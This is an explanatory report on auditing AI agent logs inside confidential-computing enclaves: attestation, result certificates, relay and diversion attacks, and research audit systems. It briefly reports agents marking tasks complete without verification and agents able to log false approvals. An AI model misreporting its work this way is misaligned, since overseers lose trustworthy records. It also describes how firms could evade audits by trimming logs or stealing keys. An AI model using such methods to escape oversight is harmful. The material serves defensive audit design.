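# Auditing AI agent logs inside confidential computing enclaves

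## The logs, the parties and the enclave

An enclave audit lets an outsider get answers from a company's private records without reading them. The outsider supplies a small program, which runs on the records inside an enclave, a part of the computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Only the program's answer leaves the enclave, digitally signed. Researchers have built such audits for source code and AI models. AI agent logs are another candidate, since there are good reasons both for companies to keep them private and for outsiders to check them.

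An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps by calling tools to query databases, edit files, send messages or pay invoices. The agent log is the record of its prompts, tool calls, results, approvals and actions. Here, the firm is the company that runs the agent and owns the log. The auditor is the outside party, such as a regulator, insurer, customer or opponent in court, that supplies the query and relies on the answer. The host is whoever controls the machine that runs the enclave.

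One invented example runs throughout. A firm has an AI agent do its purchasing, and over one quarter the agent writes 1,000,000 records to its log. An auditor asks how many payments above $10,000 had no recorded human approval, and the true answer is 3.

### What an agent log contains

Agent logs have no common format, but they contain similar information. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, captures the user's original request, the prompt that reached the model, the model's plans or reasoning where available, the tools it selected with their arguments and responses, changes to the environment's state, and the final reply. *AgentTrace* (2026) sorts similar material into operational records (which method ran, for how long, and with what status), cognitive records (excerpts of thoughts and plans) and contextual records (tool calls, and reads or writes of data). Shared identifiers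 and timestamps link the three types of record. Its logger writes one event when a method starts and another when it completes or fails.

The log of a single payment by the purchasing agent would therefore contain the invoice as the agent read it, some reasoning about the invoice, the call to the payment tool with payee and amount, the bank's response, and any approval. To answer the auditor's question, a program has to find the payment calls above $10,000, discard those that failed, and look for an approval that matches each of the rest.

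Studies can partly measure how closely such a trail matches events. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions with 102,233 raw records. Of the 3,548 file changes that agents requested, 40 never succeeded, so counting requests would overstate the number of changes made. Of the 322 to-do items that agents marked complete after editing, 186 had no verification between the edit and the mark. The corpus is small and covers only programming, so these rates will not carry over to purchasing. The underlying problem probably will, because part of any agent log is the agent's own account of what it did.

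Names in a log can mislead too. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while the rest run them on shared access keys or on credentials inherited from human staff. In such organisations, an approval filed under an employee's name may have come from the agent. Some events also leave no trace. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites a benchmark in which every framework tested lost at least 30% of the causal evidence an auditor would need to reconstruct what happened. The example asks about *recorded* approvals because an auditor can establish from a log that it holds no approval for a payment, but not that no manager approved the payment in person.

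### Why neither the log nor the firm's word will do

The simplest audit would be to hand over the log, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may hold the full task, intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records across 16 of their 45 sessions. A secret that enters a log once tends to recur, and the 208 high-confidence matches were repeats of only five distinct tokens.

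*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains one way credentials enter the logs. The study covered 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, and found security issues in 520. Debugging statements accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerability patterns. A developer prints a password to the screen while testing, and the agent framework copies any printed output into the model's context, from which it can easily reach the log. The purchasing agent's log would also contain negotiated prices, suppliers' bank details and perhaps customers' names.

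A firm could remove sensitive data from the log first, but a careful firm would often remove the fields an auditor needs. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data, instead of the raw content of a tool's parameters and outputs. Hashes protect secrets and still let someone confirm later that a given document is the one the agent used. But the query in the example would no longer work, because the hash of an amount doesn't show whether the amount exceeds $10,000. Someone could find out by hashing every plausible amount and comparing the results, but then the hash wouldn't have kept the amount secret.

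The other simple audit is to let the firm search the log and report the result. But a firm with three unapproved payments has a reason to report none, and an auditor who cannot see the log cannot check the report. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes current practice as a choice between full disclosure and "trust-me" assertions.

A court faced a similar choice in the copyright litigation between news organisations and OpenAI. The logs were ChatGPT conversations rather than agent logs, but the parties' positions were the same. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The plaintiffs first sought a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and later proposed to run its own search for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. The magistrate judge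 rejected the search and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and the district judge upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs. The court thought that de-identification and a protective order gave users enough privacy. An auditor without a court's powers could not count on getting so many logs, and a firm might prefer almost any alternative to handing them over.

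### Code-to-data

The alternative is to send the query to the logs and run it where they are stored, a principle called code-to-data. Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, trace it to medical research, where it predates language models. In DataSHIELD, a system for studies that span several groups of patients, analysts issue commands that run where each group's data is stored, and they receive only aggregates that disclose nothing about individuals. OpenSAFELY applies the same principle to the records of general practitioners in England. Researchers develop their code on dummy data and publish it. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), which develops OpenSAFELY at the University of Oxford, the platform runs the code inside the secure environment, and a public dashboard lists every job, who requested it and when.

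Dummy data helps people write correct queries for records they have never seen. A description of the records may be enough. Pawlak and colleagues gave a language model a 4,018-byte description of a 1.2-megabyte table of bird strikes on aircraft. The description included column names, types, ranges and a few sample values, but no rows. The model wrote a working program to rank species by the damage they caused. An auditor who knows the field names in the purchasing log could write a query in the same way.

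Medical platforms do not protect against a data holder with a stake in the result. A researcher who uses OpenSAFELY trusts the data centre to run the published code faithfully, and the data centre has little reason not to, whereas the firm in the example has a strong reason not to. Enclave audits rest on an idea that *On new data sources for the production of official statistics* proposed in 2020 for a similar problem. Companies and a statistical office would agree on the code in advance, and secure hardware would then show that exactly this code ran on the companies' data.

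### What an enclave is

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read or change any program's memory. On a rented machine, a hypervisor runs beneath the operating system, divides the physical computer into several virtual ones, and can read or change the memory of all of them. Encrypting data on disk or in transit does not prevent this, because a program has to decrypt data before computing with it. An enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment (TEE), protects data while a program is using it. According to *Confidential Computing in Edge-Cloud Hierarchy* (2023), it should prevent unauthorised parties from viewing the data in use or altering the data or code. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, call it "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer".

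An enclave relies on three mechanisms in the processor. The processor isolates the enclave, so the operating system and the hypervisor cannot read or overwrite its data. It also uses a key that stays inside the processor to encrypt whatever the enclave sends to the memory chips, so someone who taps the wires to the memory finds ciphertext. Finally, while the enclave loads, the processor computes a hash of the initial code and configuration, called a measurement. Changing a single character in the auditor's query would change the hash. Signing the measurement with a key held in the chip lets a distant party check what is running, a process called attestation.

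The measurement covers what the enclave loads at the start, which in the example is the counting program. The million log records arrive afterwards. Unless the program hashes them and reports the result, nothing in the measurement distinguishes the true log from a doctored one.

An enclave can protect a single program, as Intel's SGX does, or an entire virtual machine with its own operating system and software, as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do. Schnabl and colleagues say that protecting whole machines avoids the resource limits of SGX-type designs, especially on memory, which had made machine learning difficult. In a log audit, an SGX enclave could hold a short program that reads the purchasing records in sequence and keeps a tally. A confidential virtual machine could load the records into a standard database and answer much more complex questions, but this adds the database and the operating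 system to the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the security claim to hold. Someone has to vouch for everything in the TCB. In either design it includes the processor, so the parties also have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

### Who hosts the enclave

Whoever hosts the enclave controls the machine's power, disks and network connection, and often physical access to its chips. How the host would use that control depends on what it stands to gain.

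| Host | Knows already | Would gain by cheating | Likely means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | The whole log | A better answer, such as 0 in place of 3; advance knowledge of a secret query | Running other code, feeding in a trimmed or outdated log, signing a false answer with a stolen key |
| Auditor | The query | The log: prices, customers, credentials | Reading the enclave's memory, or watching its timing and memory accesses |
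| Cloud provider | Neither, if both arrive encrypted | The log, for itself or for someone who has bribed, hacked or compelled it; the goodwill of a paying customer | Any of the above |

A firm that hosts its own audit already owns the log, so it has no need to break into the enclave to read it. It would be tempted instead to forge the audit's answer. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) calls one way of doing this "input silencing", where the evaluator receives the document without the passages that would have lowered the document's score. Deleting three payments from the log before it reaches the enclave would be an example.

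The firm may also want to learn the query. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that auditors have secrets of their own, and that existing methods for outside evaluation of AI systems protect those secrets poorly. A firm that knew the $10,000 threshold in advance could tell its agent to split large payments into smaller ones.

When the auditor is the host, the main risk is instead that it will read the log. It has no reason to falsify a result that only it will see, but an auditor that plans to show the result to a court might want to report a number larger than 3.

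Giving the machine to a third party seems to be the neutral solution. *Confidential Attestation* (2020) describes such a data market, where the data owner and the code supplier upload their data and code through secure channels to a platform that neither trusts. *Data Station* (2023) describes a similar escrow. It decrypts data only into memory that an AMD processor keeps encrypted, and it repeats the attestation whenever its software restarts, so that nobody can swap in another version. In this arrangement the log leaves the firm's premises, and "stays" means only that it stays closed to everyone else.

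The host may be less neutral than it appears, however. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot in which outside evaluators tested a Google DeepMind model with prompts that DeepMind was not supposed to see. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the host and the audited party belonged to the same company, and only the hardware and the software around it kept Google from seeing the test questions.

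Any host can also switch the machine off. An enclave cannot prevent this denial of service, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude it from their threat model, but the auditor will at least notice that no answer came.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose the auditor receives a signed message containing the number 3. The auditor wants to conclude that the log shows three payments above $10,000 without a recorded human approval, and the firm wants to conclude that it disclosed only this number. Both conclusions are correct only if five premises are true, and any one of them can be false while the other four are true.

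1. The approved code ran in a genuine enclave. Otherwise the 3 could have come from a different program, or from someone typing it in.

2. The code read the complete, current log. An honest program in a genuine enclave will count two payments if the firm has deleted the record of the third, or none if the firm supplies last month's version from before the payments took place.

3. The query measures what the auditor means. The program needs a rule for what counts as one payment, as an approval and as a human. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for auditing private source code, ties the meaning of a verdict to the measured auditing program and its public configuration, which leaves the parties to judge whether that configuration asks the right thing. Bicakci draws the same line for grant evaluation, where attestation can certify that the declared model and scoring rubric processed an unmodified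 application, but not that the resulting decision was good.

4. Nothing beyond the agreed answer got out. The log could escape through the enclave's memory, through the way the program behaves while it runs, or through the answers themselves if the auditor may ask many questions.

5. The signature can still be relied on when someone reads it. An auditor may file the result today and produce it in a dispute two years later. If in the meantime someone has extracted signing keys from chips of the same type, a reader needs some way to tell the old, honest signature from a forgery made last week.

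## What a signed enclave result proves

The evidence for the first premise, that the approved code ran in a genuine enclave, comes from remote attestation ("attestation" for short). In the terms of *TrustMee* (2026), a design for attestation software, the enclave is the prover and the auditor is the remote verifier. The auditor can also pay a verification service to check the enclave's evidence.

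### From launch to signature

Intel's and AMD's procedures differ in detail but follow the same sequence.

1. The host launches the enclave. It copies the counting program, or a virtual machine that contains it, into memory that the processor then closes to the host.
2. As the pieces arrive, the processor hashes them into the measurement. After the launch the host cannot change that value.
3. The auditor sends a nonce, which is a random number chosen for this one request.
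4. The enclave asks the chip for a signed report. The report contains the measurement, the firmware version, a flag for any debugging mode that leaves the enclave's memory readable, and 64 bytes that the program fills as it likes. The program puts the nonce there, usually hashed together with other values.
5. The auditor checks the signature. It cannot know the key of every chip in the world, so the vendor issues a certificate for each chip's key, signed with an intermediate key, and certifies the intermediate key with its root key. The auditor needs only the root key, which it should get from the vendor and not from the firm.
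6. The auditor compares the firmware version with the vendor's list of versions that have known flaws, and looks for the chip's key on the lists of revoked keys.

The auditor has to choose the nonce. A machine that picks its own can generate a report in advance and present it after its state has changed (Sardar, 2026, *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, a draft on remote attestation procedures).

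On AMD's chips, the firmware derives the signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from the TCB version, according to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). A chip with outdated firmware therefore cannot normally sign as if it were up to date. All of this assumes that the key never leaves the chip, but researchers have extracted such keys through hardware flaws. The lists in the last step also change, so a report that passes today may fail next year.

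An auditor who delegates the checking must also trust the verifier, which Sardar counts as part of the auditor's own TCB. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, notes that a verifier consulted at the time of each check also learns which parties are dealing with each other and when. A regulator making a discreet inquiry might not want to reveal this.

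### From source code to measurement

The measurement covers machine code, but people review source code. To connect the two, the auditor has to compile the source and compute the measurement it should produce. This is difficult with ordinary build tools because they insert the date, folder names and other details of the machine they run on. Two people who compile the same source therefore often get files that differ in a few bytes and have different measurements.

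A reproducible build removes the variation. The developers fix the exact version of every tool and library, set the dates to a constant, and put files in a fixed order, so that anyone who follows the same build instructions gets an identical file. The firm and the auditor can then each build the counting program, compute the expected measurement, and compare it with the one in the report. For a confidential virtual machine, the instructions must also cover the operating system and the start-up settings. On AMD's SEV-SNP, even the number of virtual processors affects the measurement.

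A match shows that the enclave loaded what this source compiles to. It doesn't rule out a compromised compiler, because both parties would use the same one and get the same bad program.

### The certificate for the purchasing log

A bare report doesn't contain an answer, so the auditor needs a result certificate that ties the answer to a particular question, log and machine. For the purchasing audit, where the answer is 3, the certificate would have seven fields.

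| Field | Value in the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Query hash | Hash of the query, including the $10,000 threshold | The firm runs the query with a threshold of $100,000 and presents the result, 0 |
| Log commitment | Hash that binds the firm to its 1,000,000 records | The firm deletes three records before the run, and nobody can establish later which version the enclave read |
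| Time range | July 1 to September 30 | The firm counts one quiet week |
| Answer | 3 | The host changes the 3 to a 0 on its way to the auditor |
| Nonce | The auditor's random number | The firm runs the audit in August and presents the result in October as new |
| Enclave public key | A key whose private half the enclave generated | An impostor supplies its own key, and the firm encrypts the log so that the impostor can read it |
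| Firmware version | The version the chip reports | The auditor accepts a result from a chip with a known flaw |

The first six fields don't fit into 64 bytes, but their hash does:

report data = SHA-512(query hash ‖ log commitment ‖ time range ‖ answer ‖ nonce ‖ enclave public key)

SHA-512 is a standard hash function with a 64-byte output, and ‖ joins one value to the next. The enclave sends the six values in readable form with the report, and the auditor hashes them and checks that the result matches the hash in the report. The chip itself adds the firmware version and the measurement to the report.

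The query hash is redundant if the measured code includes the threshold and the rules for recognising an approval. If the enclave instead holds a general database that receives its query after launch, the measurement is the same for every query, and only the query hash shows whether the threshold was $10,000 or $100,000. The nonce shows that the run is recent, but not that the log is, since the firm can feed August's log into a run in October. To catch that, the auditor needs a commitment to the current log made before the audit.

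The firm needs the enclave's public key before the run to encrypt the log. The enclave can issue a first report containing a nonce and the key, then repeat the key in the final certificate. The auditor and the firm then know that the same enclave received the log and produced the answer.

An alternative layout puts only the public key in the report and has the enclave sign each answer with the private key. One report can then cover thousands of answers, but anyone who steals the private key can sign an answer of 0. If the report data held all six values, the thief would also have to get a new report from the chip.

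The auditor needs to compare the measurements even when everything else is in order. AMD's firmware signs the report data without interpreting it, as Sardar and colleagues note. The firm could load its own program into a genuine enclave and have it report an answer of 0 with the right query hash, commitment and nonce. The chip would sign the report and the certificate chain would be valid, so the auditor could detect the substitution only from the measurement.

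### What attestation leaves open

A valid attestation report supports only the claim that specific code ran. People often mistake it for evidence that the code is correct, that the input was true, or that the machine is located where its operator says it is.

Mihalcea stresses that evidence reflects the machine's state when the chip produced it and cannot guarantee that the state will last as long as the connection. Asking for new reports at intervals reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. A counting program that reads the log once and stops leaves little time for interference, but a malicious record could still compromise it. The purchasing log contains text from suppliers' invoices, and an invoice crafted to exploit a bug in the program could change what the program does without changing its measurement.

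Checking that the program is correct is up to whoever reviews its source. If the program compared amounts as text instead of as numbers, for example, it would rank 9500 above 10000, because 9 sorts after 1, and count thousands of small payments as large ones. The enclave would still run the program as written, and the chip would sign the wrong total.

A signature does not prove that the input log is complete or accurate. A log with three missing records can be hashed like any other. A complete log can also contain false entries, so if the agent wrote "approved by manager" when no manager had approved anything, the program will still count an approval.

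Location matters because someone with physical access to a machine can attack it in ways that a remote intruder cannot. The measurement covers software. A talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM (2026) pointed out that the measurement does not include the server's hostname, so a connection can end up in a different data centre without changing it. A report may contain an identifier for the chip, but this only helps if someone trustworthy has recorded where the chip is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse the machines they house, so that a client can check whose machine produced a report, though the client then has to trust the organisation.

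### When the report comes from another machine

A genuine report can also come from the wrong enclave. If a cloud provider hosts the purchasing audit, the firm has to send its log over a network, normally using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server presents a certificate that ties its name to a public key. A hacked server can still present a valid certificate. Attested TLS adds an enclave's report, which the chip signs before, during or after the handshake.

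Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, distinguishes three attacks on such combinations. In a replay, the attacker presents an old report from the same machine. In a relay, the attacker passes the client's request to a genuine enclave and presents that enclave's report as its own. In a diversion, the attacker redirects the connection to a machine whose attestation key it has already obtained. Press coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) conflates diversion and relay, but Sardar's group reported them in separate papers.

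*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes the diversion attack on Intel's RA-TLS, which uses a report signed before the handshake, and on a draft internet standard that requests one during it. Both send the report in place of the usual certificate, so the client checks what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in an enclave. If one of those enclaves is compromised, every client of that software is at risk. A firm that meant to send its purchasing log to a large cloud provider could send it to a machine the attacker owns.

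Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked at relays, and the ESORICS 2026 security conference accepted their paper. They started from a protocol in which they had already fixed the diversion problem. Then they took seven ways of binding a report to a connection during the handshake and modelled them in ProVerif, a tool that searches an idealised protocol for attacks. The designs differ in what the enclave puts into the report data:

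- the client's random number from the TLS handshake;
- a separate nonce for attestation;
- an "early exporter", a value computed from the client's first message;
- the server's public key;
- the attestation nonce with the early exporter;
- the attestation nonce with the public key;
- the attestation nonce, the public key and the early exporter together.

None of the seven stopped relay attacks. The attack is simple when a nonce is the only protection against it. Suppose a dishonest employee of the cloud provider wants the purchasing log. The employee answers the firm's connection on an ordinary computer, forwards the firm's nonce to the genuine enclave, and sends the enclave's report back. The firm finds a fresh nonce, the right measurement and a valid signature, so it encrypts the log with a key it shares with the employee's computer.

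The employee could also pass the log on to the enclave, which would return a correct certificate with the answer 3. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that a client can receive the expected result after confidentiality has been lost. A relay therefore mainly threatens the firm's secrets, or the auditor's if the query is confidential. Diversion to a machine with a stolen attestation key also threatens the answer, because the attacker can sign any number.

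### The dispute over leaked keys

Putting the server's public key in the report makes a relay harder, because an attacker who forwards the report must also sign the handshake with the matching private key. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet assume that this key may leak, through a software bug or because an operator supplied it from outside the enclave. The public vulnerability record *CVE-2026-33697* states the same condition for Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. An attacker who extracts the temporary TLS key can relay the session, because the report is tied to the key and not to the connection.

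Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, defend attestation during the handshake. Their design hashes both sides' opening messages together with the server's public key. It requires the private key to be created in the enclave and stay there, which they argue makes relays fail. Sardar and colleagues object that the hash does not prevent relays because it contains no secret shared by the client and the server.

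The disagreement is largely about whether a protocol should stay secure if that key leaks. An attacker who can read a key from the enclave's memory can often read the log there too, and no handshake would prevent that. But a key can also be compromised on its own. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. An attacker might be able to guess a TLS key generated from those numbers, even if the rest of the enclave was sound. They do not show that this has happened in any attested TLS system. Still, a leaked key in a log audit would expose a whole quarter's records at once, which is a good reason to prefer a protocol that stays secure without relying on that key alone. Sheffer and colleagues say that their design still needs formal validation.

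### Affected systems and the standards response

The analysis covered products in use. Meta's AI system put the client's TLS random number in the report. Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, instead combined the attestation nonce with the public key, as Meta's updated specification now does. SC Media identifies the Meta product as Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed it at length without finding the relay attack, according to Sardar's talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

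Several developers have confirmed the problem, so the finding doesn't rest on the researchers' model alone. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, and the flaw was rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. In July the consortium's prototype was declared vulnerable and archived, and those who wrote the draft standard withdrew it. Edgeless Systems also published an advisory that month. Privasys, another developer, moved to attestation after the handshake in September. At that point, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

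Attestation after the handshake is also the remedy that Sardar's group proposes. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*, gives the construction. Once the connection exists, the client sends a nonce *n*, and each side derives a value *E* from the connection's own secret:

E = TLS-Exporter("attestationRD", n, L)

report data = Hash(K ‖ E)

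Here *L* is the length of the output and *K* is the server's public key. A relaying attacker has one connection to the firm and another to the enclave. The two connections have different secrets and give different values of *E*, so the enclave's report doesn't match what the firm computes, even if the attacker has the server's private TLS key. The server also proves it has a long-term key that establishes its identity, which addresses diversion. Sardar knows of no attack on this approach, but work on a formal proof is still under way.

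The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on the subject called *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. Its charter calls for a protocol that leaves TLS unchanged, and for formal analysis alongside the drafting. Mihalcea's document for the group lists binding attestation to the specific connection as a goal, citing the vulnerability in Cocos AI, and adds binding to a machine identifier to defend against diversion. It also calls for attestation to complement ordinary certificates, not replace them.

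By September 20, 2026, the group had adopted only that document of goals and use cases, according to the IETF's list. The two rival protocols, one for attestation during the handshake and one for attestation after it, were still individual proposals. Four of the five people who wrote the first, including Sheffer and Mihalcea, also worked with Sardar on the second, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (2026).

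A firm that cannot wait for a standard can encrypt its log with the enclave's public key from the first report, before sending it over TLS. The employee in the middle would then receive only ciphertext. The log's protection would again depend on the enclave keeping its private key secret, but no longer on the TLS connection.

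## Audit systems that bring the check to the data

Researchers have built or specified several systems that could produce a certificate like the one for the purchasing log. Attestable Audits runs safety tests on a hidden AI model. Agentic Witnessing has a language model inspect private source code. Auditor-in-a-Box runs a program that two parties have signed, and its worked example uses chat messages. None of the published tests of these systems used an AI agent's log, so their results apply only partly to log audits.

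### Attestable Audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. It is hard to run on a secret model. Either the developer gives the auditor the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), or the auditor gives the developer the questions, and the developer can then train the model on them. Schnabl and colleagues have both parties send their secrets to an enclave instead. The enclave runs on a third party's machines, which neither side has to trust. The design has six goals:

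- Model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- Audit verifiability: the result is tied to an approved version of the audit.
- Confidentiality: the weights and the test data stay secret.
- Transparency: anyone can see the hashes of the enclave software, model and audit, and can repeat the build.
- Statelessness: nothing from one session remains for the next.
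- Output verifiability: a customer can check that a reply came from the audited model.

In a log audit, the log would take the model's place. The first five goals would carry over almost unchanged, but the sixth has no counterpart, because nobody keeps using a log the way customers keep using a model.

The system works in three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, an enclave compresses it and signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
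2. A fresh enclave publishes an attestation containing its public key. The developer encrypts the model for that key, and the auditor does the same with the audit code and test data. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the code in a sandbox, and releases one aggregate score. The score and an attestation go into a public log.
3. When the developer later offers the model to customers, another enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the public log. It shuts down if they differ. Otherwise it signs each reply, together with the audit score.

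In the description, the audit's attestation covers the score, but in the pseudocode, the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the audit and publishes the score separately. Anyone who relayed the score could then change it. To prevent this, an implementation would have to follow the description.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's technology for isolating virtual machines, so Amazon was both the host and the hardware vendor. They compressed Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters, to 4 bits per weight and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

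The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the $2.61 cost of running the model on a conventional processor without an enclave. Switching from the GPU to that processor therefore raised the cost about 22 times, and adding the enclave then roughly doubled it. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the total overhead to about five times.

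These costs would matter for the purchasing log only if a language model had to read all of it. At an assumed 200 tokens per record, the log would be 200 million tokens long. At the prototype's rates, processing it would take more than three years and $11,600 on one machine, or 11 days and $240 on the GPU. Both estimates are probably too high, because models read faster than they write. A conventional program that compares amounts and looks up approvals avoids these costs.

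### Pilots with GPU enclaves

The Attestable Audits prototype used a public model and public benchmarks, so it had no real secrets to protect. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has gone further with PySyft, its software for running code on another organisation's private data.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal of an evaluation with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Each organisation supplied a private asset and a mock version with the same structure. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. An enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU then ran the code on the private assets, sent the result to the researcher, and shut down.

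The old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for real assets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data and computing took 71 seconds. Most of the rest was spent writing and approving the code, even though the participants were cooperating and on a call together. A firm that distrusts its auditor would probably take far longer to approve a query.

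The pilot on Google's own cloud, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, used real secrets. According to OpenMined, the group AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The unreleased prompts came from the benchmark consortium MLCommons and the Singapore institute. The GPU enclaves hid these prompts from Google DeepMind and the model's weights from the evaluators. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which either party may rent the enclave, and the enclave produces a signed hash of its software before the parties upload their assets.

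The pilot is good evidence that a large company's lawyers and security staff can agree to put a valuable asset in an enclave with an outsider's code. It is weaker evidence about log audits, because Google had to protect a model's weights, whereas a firm with a purchasing log would also have to protect its customers and suppliers, who have no say in the arrangement.

### Agentic Witnessing

Conventional code cannot answer some of the questions an auditor might ask, such as whether a codebase implements the system described in a research paper. Rowstron gives these questions to a language-model agent inside an enclave. In Rowstron's terms, this enclaved agent is the Auditor, the firm that owns the data is the Prover, and the auditor who wants the answers is the Verifier.

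The data stays on the firm's own hardware, and the enclaved agent fetches what it needs:

1. The firm signs a ticket containing a random session number, the time and two limits, for example 40 questions in the session and 50 data requests per question.
2. The firm starts the enclave. The enclave's attestation covers its measurement, a new public key and the ticket.
3. The firm hashes every file and sends the enclaved agent a signed list of the hashes. The hash of this list is the corpus hash.
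4. The auditor sends a question. The agent lists, searches and reads the firm's files to answer it, and aborts the audit if a file's hash differs from the one on the list.
5. A fixed filter lets through only one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error.
6. The firm countersigns the answer, and the enclave signs a certificate for the auditor.

During the session, the firm and the enclaved agent each maintain a hash chain:

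H₀ = Hash(corpus hash ‖ ticket)

Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

Here *qᵢ* is the agent's *i*-th request and *aᵢ* is the firm's response. Each hash depends on the previous one, so changing an early response would change every hash after it. Both parties sign the chain as it grows, so neither can later deny what it sent. If the firm plants text in a file to mislead the model, the chain will preserve evidence of this but won't prevent it.

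At the end of the session, the enclave encrypts the full transcript and the agent's reasoning so that only the firm can read them. The auditor also gets a copy but can open it only with the firm's help. In a court case, the firm could use the record to show how the agent reached its answer.

Rowstron tested the system on 21 public code repositories that accompanied research papers, treating the code as private. For each repository, a second agent on the auditor's side broke five broad questions into a total of 23 to 54 narrow ones. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. For 18 repositories, the system concluded that the code implemented the paper, and for 19 it found good evidence that the paper's results came from the code. The other five answers to these two questions were unexpected but seemed correct on human inspection.

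As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each repository. All 42 answers to the same two questions were correctly "no". The other three questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The choice of paper should not affect these answers, yet 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron gives the share as less than 20%, which is right only if the total includes the two questions about the paper. An auditor who got a "no" to such a question would have reason to ask it again.

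Rowstron also compared the answers with those of Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the code and the papers. Gemini CLI agreed with every answer about the papers and disagreed with 11 of the 63 other answers. In one repository, it found only empty skeletons of source files, although the agent in the enclave had judged the code complete. Both systems used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and could have made the same mistakes, so their agreement is limited evidence that the answers are correct.

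The experiment emulated both the enclave and its attestation because Rowstron's processor did not support AMD's enclaves. The language model ran remotely at Google, which received whatever the agent sent it from the files. This arrangement hides the firm's data from the auditor but not from the model's provider. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and expects providers to offer models that run in enclaves. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing such a service.

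Yes-or-no answers would be awkward but sufficient for the purchasing log. An auditor could ask whether the number of unapproved payments is more than 0 (true), more than 1 (true), more than 3 (false) and more than 2 (true), and conclude that it is 3. Finding the payments is harder. An agent with 50 data requests per question cannot page through 1,000,000 records, so it would have to rely on a search tool operated by the firm. A dishonest firm could leave the three payments out of the results. Rowstron notes that the agent can detect this if it later requests a file that an earlier search should have returned. However, an agent that never learns of a payment has no reason to request its record.

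The firm also supplies the session number in the ticket, so the auditor can't rely on that number to show that the attestation is recent. The certificate needs the firm's countersignature, and the firm can refuse to sign if it dislikes an answer. The auditor would notice the refusal but would have no certificate to show anyone else.

### Auditor-in-a-Box

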